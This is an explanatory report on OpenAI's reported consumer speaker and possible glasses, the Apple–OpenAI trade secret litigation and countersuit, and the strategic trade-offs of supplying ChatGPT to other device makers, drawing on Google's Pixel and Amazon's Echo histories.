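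| When | Source | Form | Price | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Altman, on a recording | Fits in a pocket or on a desk | Not given | Late 2026 |
| September 2025 | Unnamed sources | Speaker without a display; glasses, recorder and pin also considered | Not given | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| February 2026 | Unnamed sources | Speaker with a camera | $200 to $300 | Early 2027 |
| July 2026 | Unnamed sources | Portable speaker with a camera and moving parts | Not given | Not given |
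| August 2026 | Unnamed sources | Doughnut-shaped speaker | More than $300 | 2027 |

The device is quite likely to be a speaker. Two news organisations have reported this, although both may have relied on some of the same people, and the reported form has changed little since September 2025. The price is less certain, because companies often settle it shortly before launch.

The keypad, Codex Micro, is OpenAI's first hardware product and reached customers the day after Bloomberg's July report. OpenAI made it with Work Louder, a small keyboard company, for people who use Codex. It is a computer accessory and is separate from io's consumer device.

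### The "family of devices"

Brockman told the technology journalist Joanna Stern in a video interview in late July that a "family of devices" was "coming soon." He said people would find the devices useful and want them in their lives, but he wouldn't say what form they would take, according to Android Authority.

Given the February court filing, customers would have to wait at least seven months from the interview, so he may have meant an unveiling when he said "soon". With less than four weeks of 2026 left, OpenAI had not unveiled a device and was close to missing Lehane's target.

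OpenAI has since repeated the phrase in court, saying in an October filing that it was "developing a new family of devices designed for the AI era" (quoted in Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker*, 2026, a reprint of a Bloomberg story). This confirms that OpenAI plans more than one device, but not that the first is a speaker.

### What Apple alleges

Apple filed its lawsuit in federal court in San Jose, California, on July 10, 2026. Apple (2026) accuses OpenAI, io, Tan and an engineer named Chang Liu of taking its trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Apple also accuses Tan and Liu of breaking their employment agreements.

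The most detailed allegations are about Liu, who left Apple for OpenAI in January 2026 after eight years. Apple says he kept a work laptop and discovered in February that a bug still gave him access to Apple's network storage. He wrote "LOL" and called it "so funny" in a message to a friend who still worked at Apple. Over several weeks he allegedly downloaded dozens of confidential files, including a presentation on how Apple makes and tests circuit boards. Apple says he also told the friend how to copy files without the security team noticing, and she joined OpenAI in April.

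Apple accuses Tan of using what he knew about its unreleased products when he interviewed Apple employees for jobs at OpenAI. He allegedly asked about one product by its internal code name and told candidates to bring "actual parts" to a "show and tell" session. One candidate replied that he hadn't known employees could take parts out of the office.

Apple also alleges that OpenAI and its partners got one of Apple's suppliers to use a secret metal-finishing technique for OpenAI by misleading it into thinking Apple had given permission. Apple says OpenAI has also engaged Luxshare and Goertek, both established Apple suppliers, for components.

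Apple doesn't identify an OpenAI product that copies one of its own, and it says it knows almost nothing about what happens inside OpenAI. Its evidence comes largely from its own computers and systems, so it shows more clearly what employees took or said than what OpenAI did with the information. Bloomberg reports that people at OpenAI consider the speaker different from anything Apple plans to release. If so, Apple's product designs may not help OpenAI much, but information about testing, materials and suppliers would help with almost any device.

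More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, according to Apple. Hiring them is generally legal, since California doesn't enforce most agreements that prevent people from joining a competitor, and engineers can take their general skills with them. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, thought at least some of what Apple alleges is legal, according to the San Francisco Examiner's *OpenAI preps for what could be another bitter battle* (2026). The court will have to distinguish the employees' general knowledge from anything they took from Apple.

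### How OpenAI answered

OpenAI says it neither has nor wants Apple's trade secrets. It gave its fullest public answer on August 3 in an open letter, *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026). In it, OpenAI says that Tan has always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information, and that former Apple employees often keep access to files because Apple fails to revoke it.

OpenAI also published messages in which Apple employees asked Liu for help after he had left. In January he let a former colleague stay signed in to his iCloud account to copy work files. In February and March the colleague asked him about technical details and whom to contact. Another person in the March conversation called it "highly irregular" and asked to be removed.

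The messages weaken Apple's account of Liu as a former employee who was only taking information, because they show him helping Apple. They don't explain why he would download dozens of files while working for OpenAI, as Apple alleges he did, and they are unrelated to Tan's job interviews.

The companies also disagree about whether OpenAI ignored a warning from Apple. Apple's complaint says that it raised its concerns in February and that OpenAI never responded. OpenAI replied that Apple's lawyer had emailed the wrong person. Both accounts seem incomplete, based on the emails OpenAI published. The lawyer did send a letter to OpenAI's general counsel, then mistakenly sent him a second message meant for a former Apple employee, thanking him for a phone call they had never had. The general counsel complained to Apple about the second message, but the published emails include no reply from him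 to the letter.

On August 6 OpenAI published a motion asking the court to dismiss the case. The company argued that Apple had not shown that it owned "a protectable trade secret" or plausibly alleged that any defendant had misused one, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026), a Reuters story.

### Where the case stands

In August, Apple asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop OpenAI from using Apple's information while the case continued. At a hearing on October 14, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant one. But he called Apple's request to inspect every device and file store containing its secrets a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer replied that the company would limit its inspections to a small number of employees.

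The two sides reached an agreement the next day, so Davila did not have to decide. He approved the agreement on October 16. The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026) summarises the terms from the court record. OpenAI and the other defendants may not access, use or disclose Apple's confidential information, and they must preserve evidence. They must also provide Apple's expert with copies of employees' devices and accounts that hold Apple information.

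Apple has since said the court "ordered" OpenAI to stop using its confidential information. That is technically true, because a judge's approval turns an agreement into an order, but OpenAI consented to it, and Davila did not find that OpenAI had taken or used any of Apple's secrets. Apple still got most of the protection it had asked for. In late October the court also told OpenAI to hand over more information about its recruitment and its employees' use of devices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

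OpenAI has made similar accusations against Apple. Hours before the October hearing, it told the court that an employee who had returned to Apple had sent more than 100 confidential files about OpenAI's unreleased hardware to personal accounts. The files allegedly included pictures of a device, engineering data and supplier information. Apple said it had looked for OpenAI's information, found none, and asked for more details so it could keep searching.

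OpenAI countersued Apple on November 27. It accuses Apple of unlawfully pressuring suppliers not to work with OpenAI and of using employment terms to keep engineers from leaving, according to the main news reports collected in *OpenAI Countersues Apple* (Tsai, 2026). *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Suppliers and a Former Engineer's iCloud* (Pritchard, 2026) counts 12 counterclaims, including one that Apple read a former engineer's private messages. Apple called the countersuit "a transparent attempt to distract" from its own case. Neither company has yet proved its main allegations.

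### Whether the lawsuit could delay the launch

A court seems unlikely to stop OpenAI from selling its first device in early 2027. The October agreement restricts the use of Apple's information but lets OpenAI keep developing its hardware. To block a product, Apple would probably have to file a new request and show that the device depends on something OpenAI took. The inspections could provide that evidence, but none is public so far.

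Apple is also asking for a permanent injunction and damages, which it could get only by winning the case. Even if Apple wins, federal trade secret law lets a judge, in exceptional circumstances, allow continued use of the secrets in return for a royalty. Large trade secret cases often take years, so a final judgment will probably come after the planned launch.

OpenAI could still lose time in other ways. If the inspections found Apple's metal-finishing technique in OpenAI's design, OpenAI would need a different finish, and would then have to make and test new samples. Engineers who have to hand over devices and answer lawyers' questions have less time for the product. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that the dispute could significantly hinder OpenAI's move into hardware in the near term (*Apple's Trade Secret Claims Could Disrupt OpenAI's Hardware Plans*).

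Suppliers may be the bigger problem. A factory that earns much of its income from Apple has good reason to be cautious about a first order from OpenAI, even if Apple never threatens it. OpenAI alleges in its countersuit that Apple has also pressured suppliers directly. OpenAI has an interest in making that claim, because it could then blame Apple for a late product. But a supplier that withdrew a few months before production could delay the launch more than anything the court has ordered so far.

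Nothing publicly known yet indicates that the lawsuit has changed the schedule. OpenAI had ruled out shipping before the end of February 2027 long before Apple sued, and the August reports still gave 2027 as the shipping year. But that range is wide enough that OpenAI could fall several months behind schedule without outsiders being able to tell.

### Glasses in the family

OpenAI has never confirmed that it is making glasses. Altman's remark to his staff and Tan's sworn statement were both about an early prototype, so they don't rule out glasses as a later product. Altman dislikes camera glasses, but he has said some devices suit the body.

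The evidence that OpenAI is developing glasses comes from unnamed sources. The Information listed glasses as a possibility in September 2025 and again in February 2026, when it reported that OpenAI probably couldn't mass-produce them before 2028. The reported Vision Pro hire is consistent with a glasses project but doesn't show that one exists. Bloomberg's summer reports focused on the speaker, and Brockman didn't hint to Stern whether OpenAI was working on glasses.

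Glasses are therefore best treated as an idea OpenAI has considered. Their reported date is at least a year after the speaker's, and it is the least reliable date in these reports because OpenAI may not have decided to make glasses at all.

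## Whether supplying other makers helps or hurts OpenAI's own devices

A company that has both a popular service and a device can use either one to sell the other. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, calls a strategy vertical when the service is a reason to buy the device, and horizontal when the device is a way to reach the service. Apple is mostly vertical, since people who want its Messages app have to buy Apple hardware. Netflix is horizontal and tries to be on every television.

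OpenAI is trying to supply other device makers while also building its own devices. If ChatGPT works well on other companies' glasses, people have less reason to pay more than $300 for the speaker OpenAI is reportedly planning. But keeping the best of ChatGPT for the speaker would give other makers less reason to use it. Thompson long argued that OpenAI should concentrate on consumers and leave the API business to Microsoft. By October 2025 he was more sympathetic to OpenAI doing everything, because it was growing so fast that it could put off the trade-offs.

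In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published the day after OpenAI announced its Astra model, Brockman said that a shortage of computing power had forced the company to focus, and that it had dropped its video product, Sora. OpenAI kept both its device project and its API.

### What Altman said about accounts and platforms

Altman set out the plan in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* in March 2025, two months before OpenAI announced its purchase of io. He predicted that people would buy one subscription to several OpenAI products and use their OpenAI account to sign in to other companies' services, taking their credits and customised model with them. He expected most AI models to become interchangeable, and thought a site with a billion daily users would be worth more than the best model. On that view, OpenAI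 should care more about whether wearers use an OpenAI account than about who made their glasses.

Thompson replied that Facebook had struggled to be a platform for other companies while also trying to keep users' attention for itself. Altman said OpenAI wouldn't be a platform the way an operating system is. He compared OpenAI to Google, whose users sign in to other websites with their Google accounts, and said using OpenAI's sign-in would be optional.

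The comparison with Google's sign-in button fits websites better than glasses. A website's customers could still log in with a password if Google withdrew the button. But if OpenAI cut off glasses that relied on the wearer's ChatGPT account, the assistant would lose its memory and perhaps stop working.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, from October 2025, Ben Thompson asked Altman whether making hardware might scare off partners. Altman replied that ChatGPT "has to work everywhere" and that OpenAI's device wouldn't replace other devices. His reply explains why OpenAI wants partners, but not why they should feel safe working with a company that is making its own hardware.

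Altman's remarks about apps inside ChatGPT are more reassuring. OpenAI could have shown the property site Zillow's house listings in ChatGPT's own format, which Altman thought might have been slightly easier for users. Instead, it let Zillow keep its name, its own screen and its direct relationship with the customer. Unlike Zillow, though, glasses makers may one day compete with OpenAI.

Ive has been less enthusiastic about other companies' hardware. At DevDay 2025, he said it would be "absurd" to assume that AI should reach people through "legacy products" that are decades old, VentureBeat reported. Smart glasses are newer, but most depend on a phone. Even if OpenAI agrees with Ive, it could still want to earn money from devices it considers second best.

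Under the terms OpenAI introduced in September 2026, subscribers can use their plan's allowance in partners' products. That is about half of what Altman described. In the October interview, he also said he wanted the outside service to "still know you", which OpenAI has not offered its partners.

### How much other makers' devices could earn

A ChatGPT Plus subscriber pays OpenAI $480 over two years. If OpenAI sold a speaker for $300 and kept 30% after manufacturing and retail costs, a good margin for a first device, it would make $90, equal to four and a half months of Plus payments. OpenAI has to spend part of each subscription on running its models, but a new subscriber is probably still worth more to it than a speaker sale, whichever company made the device that persuaded them to subscribe.

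But glasses bring in new subscription money only if they attract people who wouldn't otherwise have paid. An existing subscriber who starts using ChatGPT through glasses still pays $20 a month but uses more computing power. ChatGPT's disappointing results in Siri suggest that availability on a popular device is not enough to sell many subscriptions.

The market for AI glasses is also small. In Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026), Cristiano Amon, the head of Qualcomm, put shipments at about 10 million a year. He thought they would probably reach 100 million a year by 2026 or 2027, but Qualcomm sells chips for such glasses and has an interest in a high forecast.

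If ChatGPT were on one in ten of those 10 million pairs, and one in 20 buyers of those ChatGPT-equipped glasses subscribed to Plus as a result, OpenAI would gain 50,000 subscribers paying a total of $12 million a year. At the same rates, 100 million pairs would bring in $120 million a year. Even that is modest for a company with 1.2 billion weekly users. API fees could add more, but few makers of $300 glasses could afford much voice use at list prices. The stronger financial reason to supply glasses makers now is that OpenAI would already have a place in the market if it became large.

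### A speaker at home and glasses outside

OpenAI's reported speaker would mostly stay at home, while glasses are most useful elsewhere. If both devices used the same ChatGPT account, the glasses could draw on what their owner had told the speaker, and each would make the other more useful. Built In, summarising early reports, writes that OpenAI's device would work with phones and computers instead of replacing them.

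For now, only glasses used as a headset for the ChatGPT app would provide this continuity. The speaker and other companies' glasses would also complement each other less if OpenAI made its own glasses, which it has considered doing, though reportedly not before 2028.

An OpenAI phone could cause trouble earlier. Ofonagoro (2026) writes in *OpenAI's Reported AI Phone* that FIH Mobile, a Foxconn subsidiary, will reportedly help assemble one. With its own phone, OpenAI could let companion apps run in the background without Apple's limits, which would help glasses makers. But it would also compete directly with the phone makers Samsung, Google and Nothing.

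Other makers would also take on the manufacturing risk. Glasses have to come in many sizes, styles and prescriptions, and a frame that goes out of fashion is hard to sell. Thompson notes that a hardware company can't serve everyone, and that Apple's reluctance to make cheap phones created an opportunity for Android. By supplying other makers, OpenAI could reach buyers of both cheap and designer frames without holding inventory of either.

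If OpenAI supplies other makers, it would give up control over quality. If a cheap microphone mishears the wearer, the wearer may blame ChatGPT. OpenAI could set minimum standards for products that carry the ChatGPT name, but strict standards would exclude some of the small makers most likely to want it.

Making its own devices might help OpenAI set those standards. Brockman made a similar argument about chips in his Stratechery interview. He said designing a chip had given OpenAI expertise it could share with suppliers such as Nvidia, because advice is better from people who have "gone through the pain". OpenAI still needs Nvidia's chips, so he had an incentive to describe the overlap as friendly. But the argument is plausible for devices, since engineers who have built a speaker around ChatGPT will know more about microphones and background noise than those who have only sold an API.

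### Why a glasses maker might refuse

A maker that builds its product around ChatGPT could be competing with its supplier, OpenAI, a few years later. OpenAI would control ChatGPT's price and how fast it improves, and might learn which features wearers use most.

In Thompson's account of the first IBM personal computer, IBM didn't want to depend on one company for processors, so it made Intel license its design to a second chipmaker, AMD. IBM didn't ask for the same protection with the operating system, and Microsoft, which controlled it, captured more of the value than anyone else.

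An OpenAI model that a maker uses through the API is like the processor, because the maker can replace it with another company's. The wearer's ChatGPT account is more like the operating system. Once people's history, preferences and connected apps are in ChatGPT, a maker can't switch to another assistant without its customers noticing. So the integration that would most improve the glasses would also make the maker most dependent on OpenAI. OpenAI avoids this kind of dependence on its own suppliers by buying chips from both Nvidia and AMD while designing its own.

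Rivals often supply each other, however. Apple has kept ChatGPT in Siri while suing OpenAI over trade secrets. A glasses maker that chose a different assistant might still be relying on a competitor, since Google and Meta are both already involved in selling glasses. A careful maker could offer two assistants, or use OpenAI only for the voice.

A device maker might also worry that OpenAI would save the best features for its own devices. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told reporters at DevDay 2025 that OpenAI's incentive was "not to keep you in", according to VentureBeat. But he was talking about software, and a company with speakers to sell has different incentives. Even so, keeping features exclusive permanently would hurt OpenAI much more than giving its own devices a few months' head start. If OpenAI sold 5 million speakers, more than 99% of ChatGPT's weekly users still wouldn't own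 one, and withholding a popular feature would give them a reason to try Gemini.

If the assistant is much the same on every device, OpenAI's speaker needs to give people another reason to buy it. Altman told Thompson that people would buy the company's device "because it's cool". That may be enough for enthusiasts, but other buyers may prefer Google's Gemini speaker, which is far cheaper. The moving parts and camera described in press reports could justify a higher price if people find them useful, and other makers can't get that hardware through an API.

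Companies with their own assistants have less reason to offer ChatGPT on their devices. In May 2025, the day before OpenAI announced its purchase of io, Google said that Warby Parker and Gentle Monster would sell glasses based on Android XR (Fast Company Middle East, 2025). Google would favour Gemini on those glasses even if OpenAI made no hardware. This gives OpenAI a reason to make its own devices, where no other company can make ChatGPT hard to find.

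### Google's experience with Android and Pixel

Google has supplied its Android operating system to other phone makers since 2008 and has sold its own Pixel phones since 2016. It counted more than 3 billion active Android devices in 2021. Nikkei Asia put Pixel shipments at about 10 million in 2023, less than 1% of smartphones shipped worldwide that year. Other makers kept using Android after Google launched the Pixel, and Google has continued to make phones.

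An earlier attempt to sell phones while supplying Android to other makers went worse. Google bought the phone maker Motorola Mobility for $12.5 billion in 2012, and other Android makers worried that Motorola would get special treatment. Google agreed to sell the phone business to Lenovo for $2.9 billion in 2014, but it kept most of the patents, so the difference in price wasn't all a loss.

Google favoured its own hardware with the Pixel, but only briefly. In October 2016 the Pixel became the first phone with Google Assistant built in. About four months later, Google announced that the assistant would come to other recent Android phones. Samsung launched its own assistant, Bixby, in spring 2017, although it had been working on voice assistants since before the Pixel.

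Google has spent heavily to keep large partners. In 2023 a Google executive confirmed in court that the company had agreed to pay Samsung $8 billion over four years to make Google's search engine, assistant and app store the defaults on Samsung phones. Google also paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari, according to court documents. Platform owners will evidently promote a competitor's service if the payment is large enough. OpenAI would need to earn a lot from each user to make similar offers.

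OpenAI has less leverage over glasses makers than Google had over phone makers. A smartphone needs an operating system, and by 2016 most makers had no realistic alternative to Android. Glasses can work without ChatGPT, and several companies sell comparable AI models. Google also gave Android away and made money from advertising and apps, while OpenAI charges for use of its API. Google didn't need to sell many Pixels, but OpenAI paid billions of dollars in stock for io, so it probably hopes for more than 1% of a market.

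### Amazon's experience with Alexa and Echo

Amazon's case is closer to OpenAI's, since it involves a speaker and a voice assistant. Amazon introduced the Echo in November 2014 and opened its Alexa assistant to other device makers for free in June 2015. In January 2019 it told The Verge that companies had sold more than 100 million devices with Alexa and that more than 150 products had it built in. The Echo remained the leading smart speaker in the United States. There is little sign that licensing Alexa took many sales from Amazon's own speakers, though nobody can know how many more Echos Amazon would have sold otherwise.

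The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices division, which makes Echo speakers, Kindles and other products, lost more than $25 billion from 2017 to 2021. Amazon had sold Echos cheaply in the hope that people would shop by voice, but most asked for music, timers and the weather. Supplying other makers neither caused nor solved this problem.

The speaker company Sonos partnered with Amazon to release a speaker with Alexa in 2017. As it prepared to go public the next year, Sonos warned investors that Amazon, a competitor, could disable Alexa on its products with limited notice. Sonos kept selling speakers with Alexa, but added Google Assistant in 2019 and its own voice control in 2022 so that it no longer depended on Amazon alone.

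Millions of people already pay for ChatGPT, which gives OpenAI an advantage Amazon lacked. Amazon didn't introduce Alexa+, a paid version of its assistant, until 2025, and included it free with Prime membership. But Amazon could cover its losses with income from its shop and cloud business, and sold its smallest Echo for $50 or less. Getting people to try a speaker that costs more than $300 is much harder. Device makers also paid nothing for Alexa, so they risked less by adding it than they would with GPT-Live.

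Neither company's own devices visibly suffered because it supplied other makers. But partners had to consider what their supplier might do next, and Sonos found alternatives. This suggests that ChatGPT on other companies' glasses is a fairly small threat to OpenAI's speaker, while OpenAI's hardware plans could make it noticeably harder to sign up glasses makers. Two cases are thin evidence, but like the IBM example, they suggest that companies become wary when a supplier is hard to replace.

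### Signs to watch

The launch of OpenAI's first consumer device, a speaker expected in 2027, will show how the company treats other makers' devices. If the speaker can start conversations or use someone's email in ways the ChatGPT app can't, it will matter how long those features stay exclusive. Google's four months of exclusivity with the Pixel is a reasonable benchmark. If a feature is still missing from other devices after a year, without a technical reason such as needing the speaker's moving parts, that would suggest OpenAI is using ChatGPT to sell hardware.

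OpenAI's terms for device makers may reveal more about its intentions than the features it offers them. If OpenAI let other makers' glasses use the wearer's ChatGPT memory, that would be strong evidence that it wants their products to work as well as its own. So would a contract guaranteeing long notice before OpenAI ended access or raised prices, the protection Sonos lacked. Requiring makers to use only OpenAI's models would make them more dependent on OpenAI, unless it offered something substantial in return.

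The camera glasses with ChatGPT that Nothing is reportedly preparing could be an early test. Keverenge suggests that the company could reserve its most advanced AI features for the more expensive pair, which would make ChatGPT part of the reason to pay more. If those glasses connect to the wearer's account and send ChatGPT what the camera sees, OpenAI will have given a possible phone competitor more than it has publicly offered any partner. A shortcut to the ChatGPT app would show very little, because Nothing's earbuds have had one since 2024.

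A large eyewear brand would be a better test than a start-up of whether makers avoid OpenAI because it may compete with them, since a large brand could choose between Google, Meta and OpenAI. If one signed a multi-year contract with OpenAI after OpenAI had announced its own glasses or phone, the fear of a future rival would look exaggerated. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because companies rarely explain refusals and the brand might object to the cost. The clearest evidence of conflict would be if a maker that already sold glasses with ChatGPT replaced it soon after OpenAI announced a competing pair, especially if the replacement was no cheaper.
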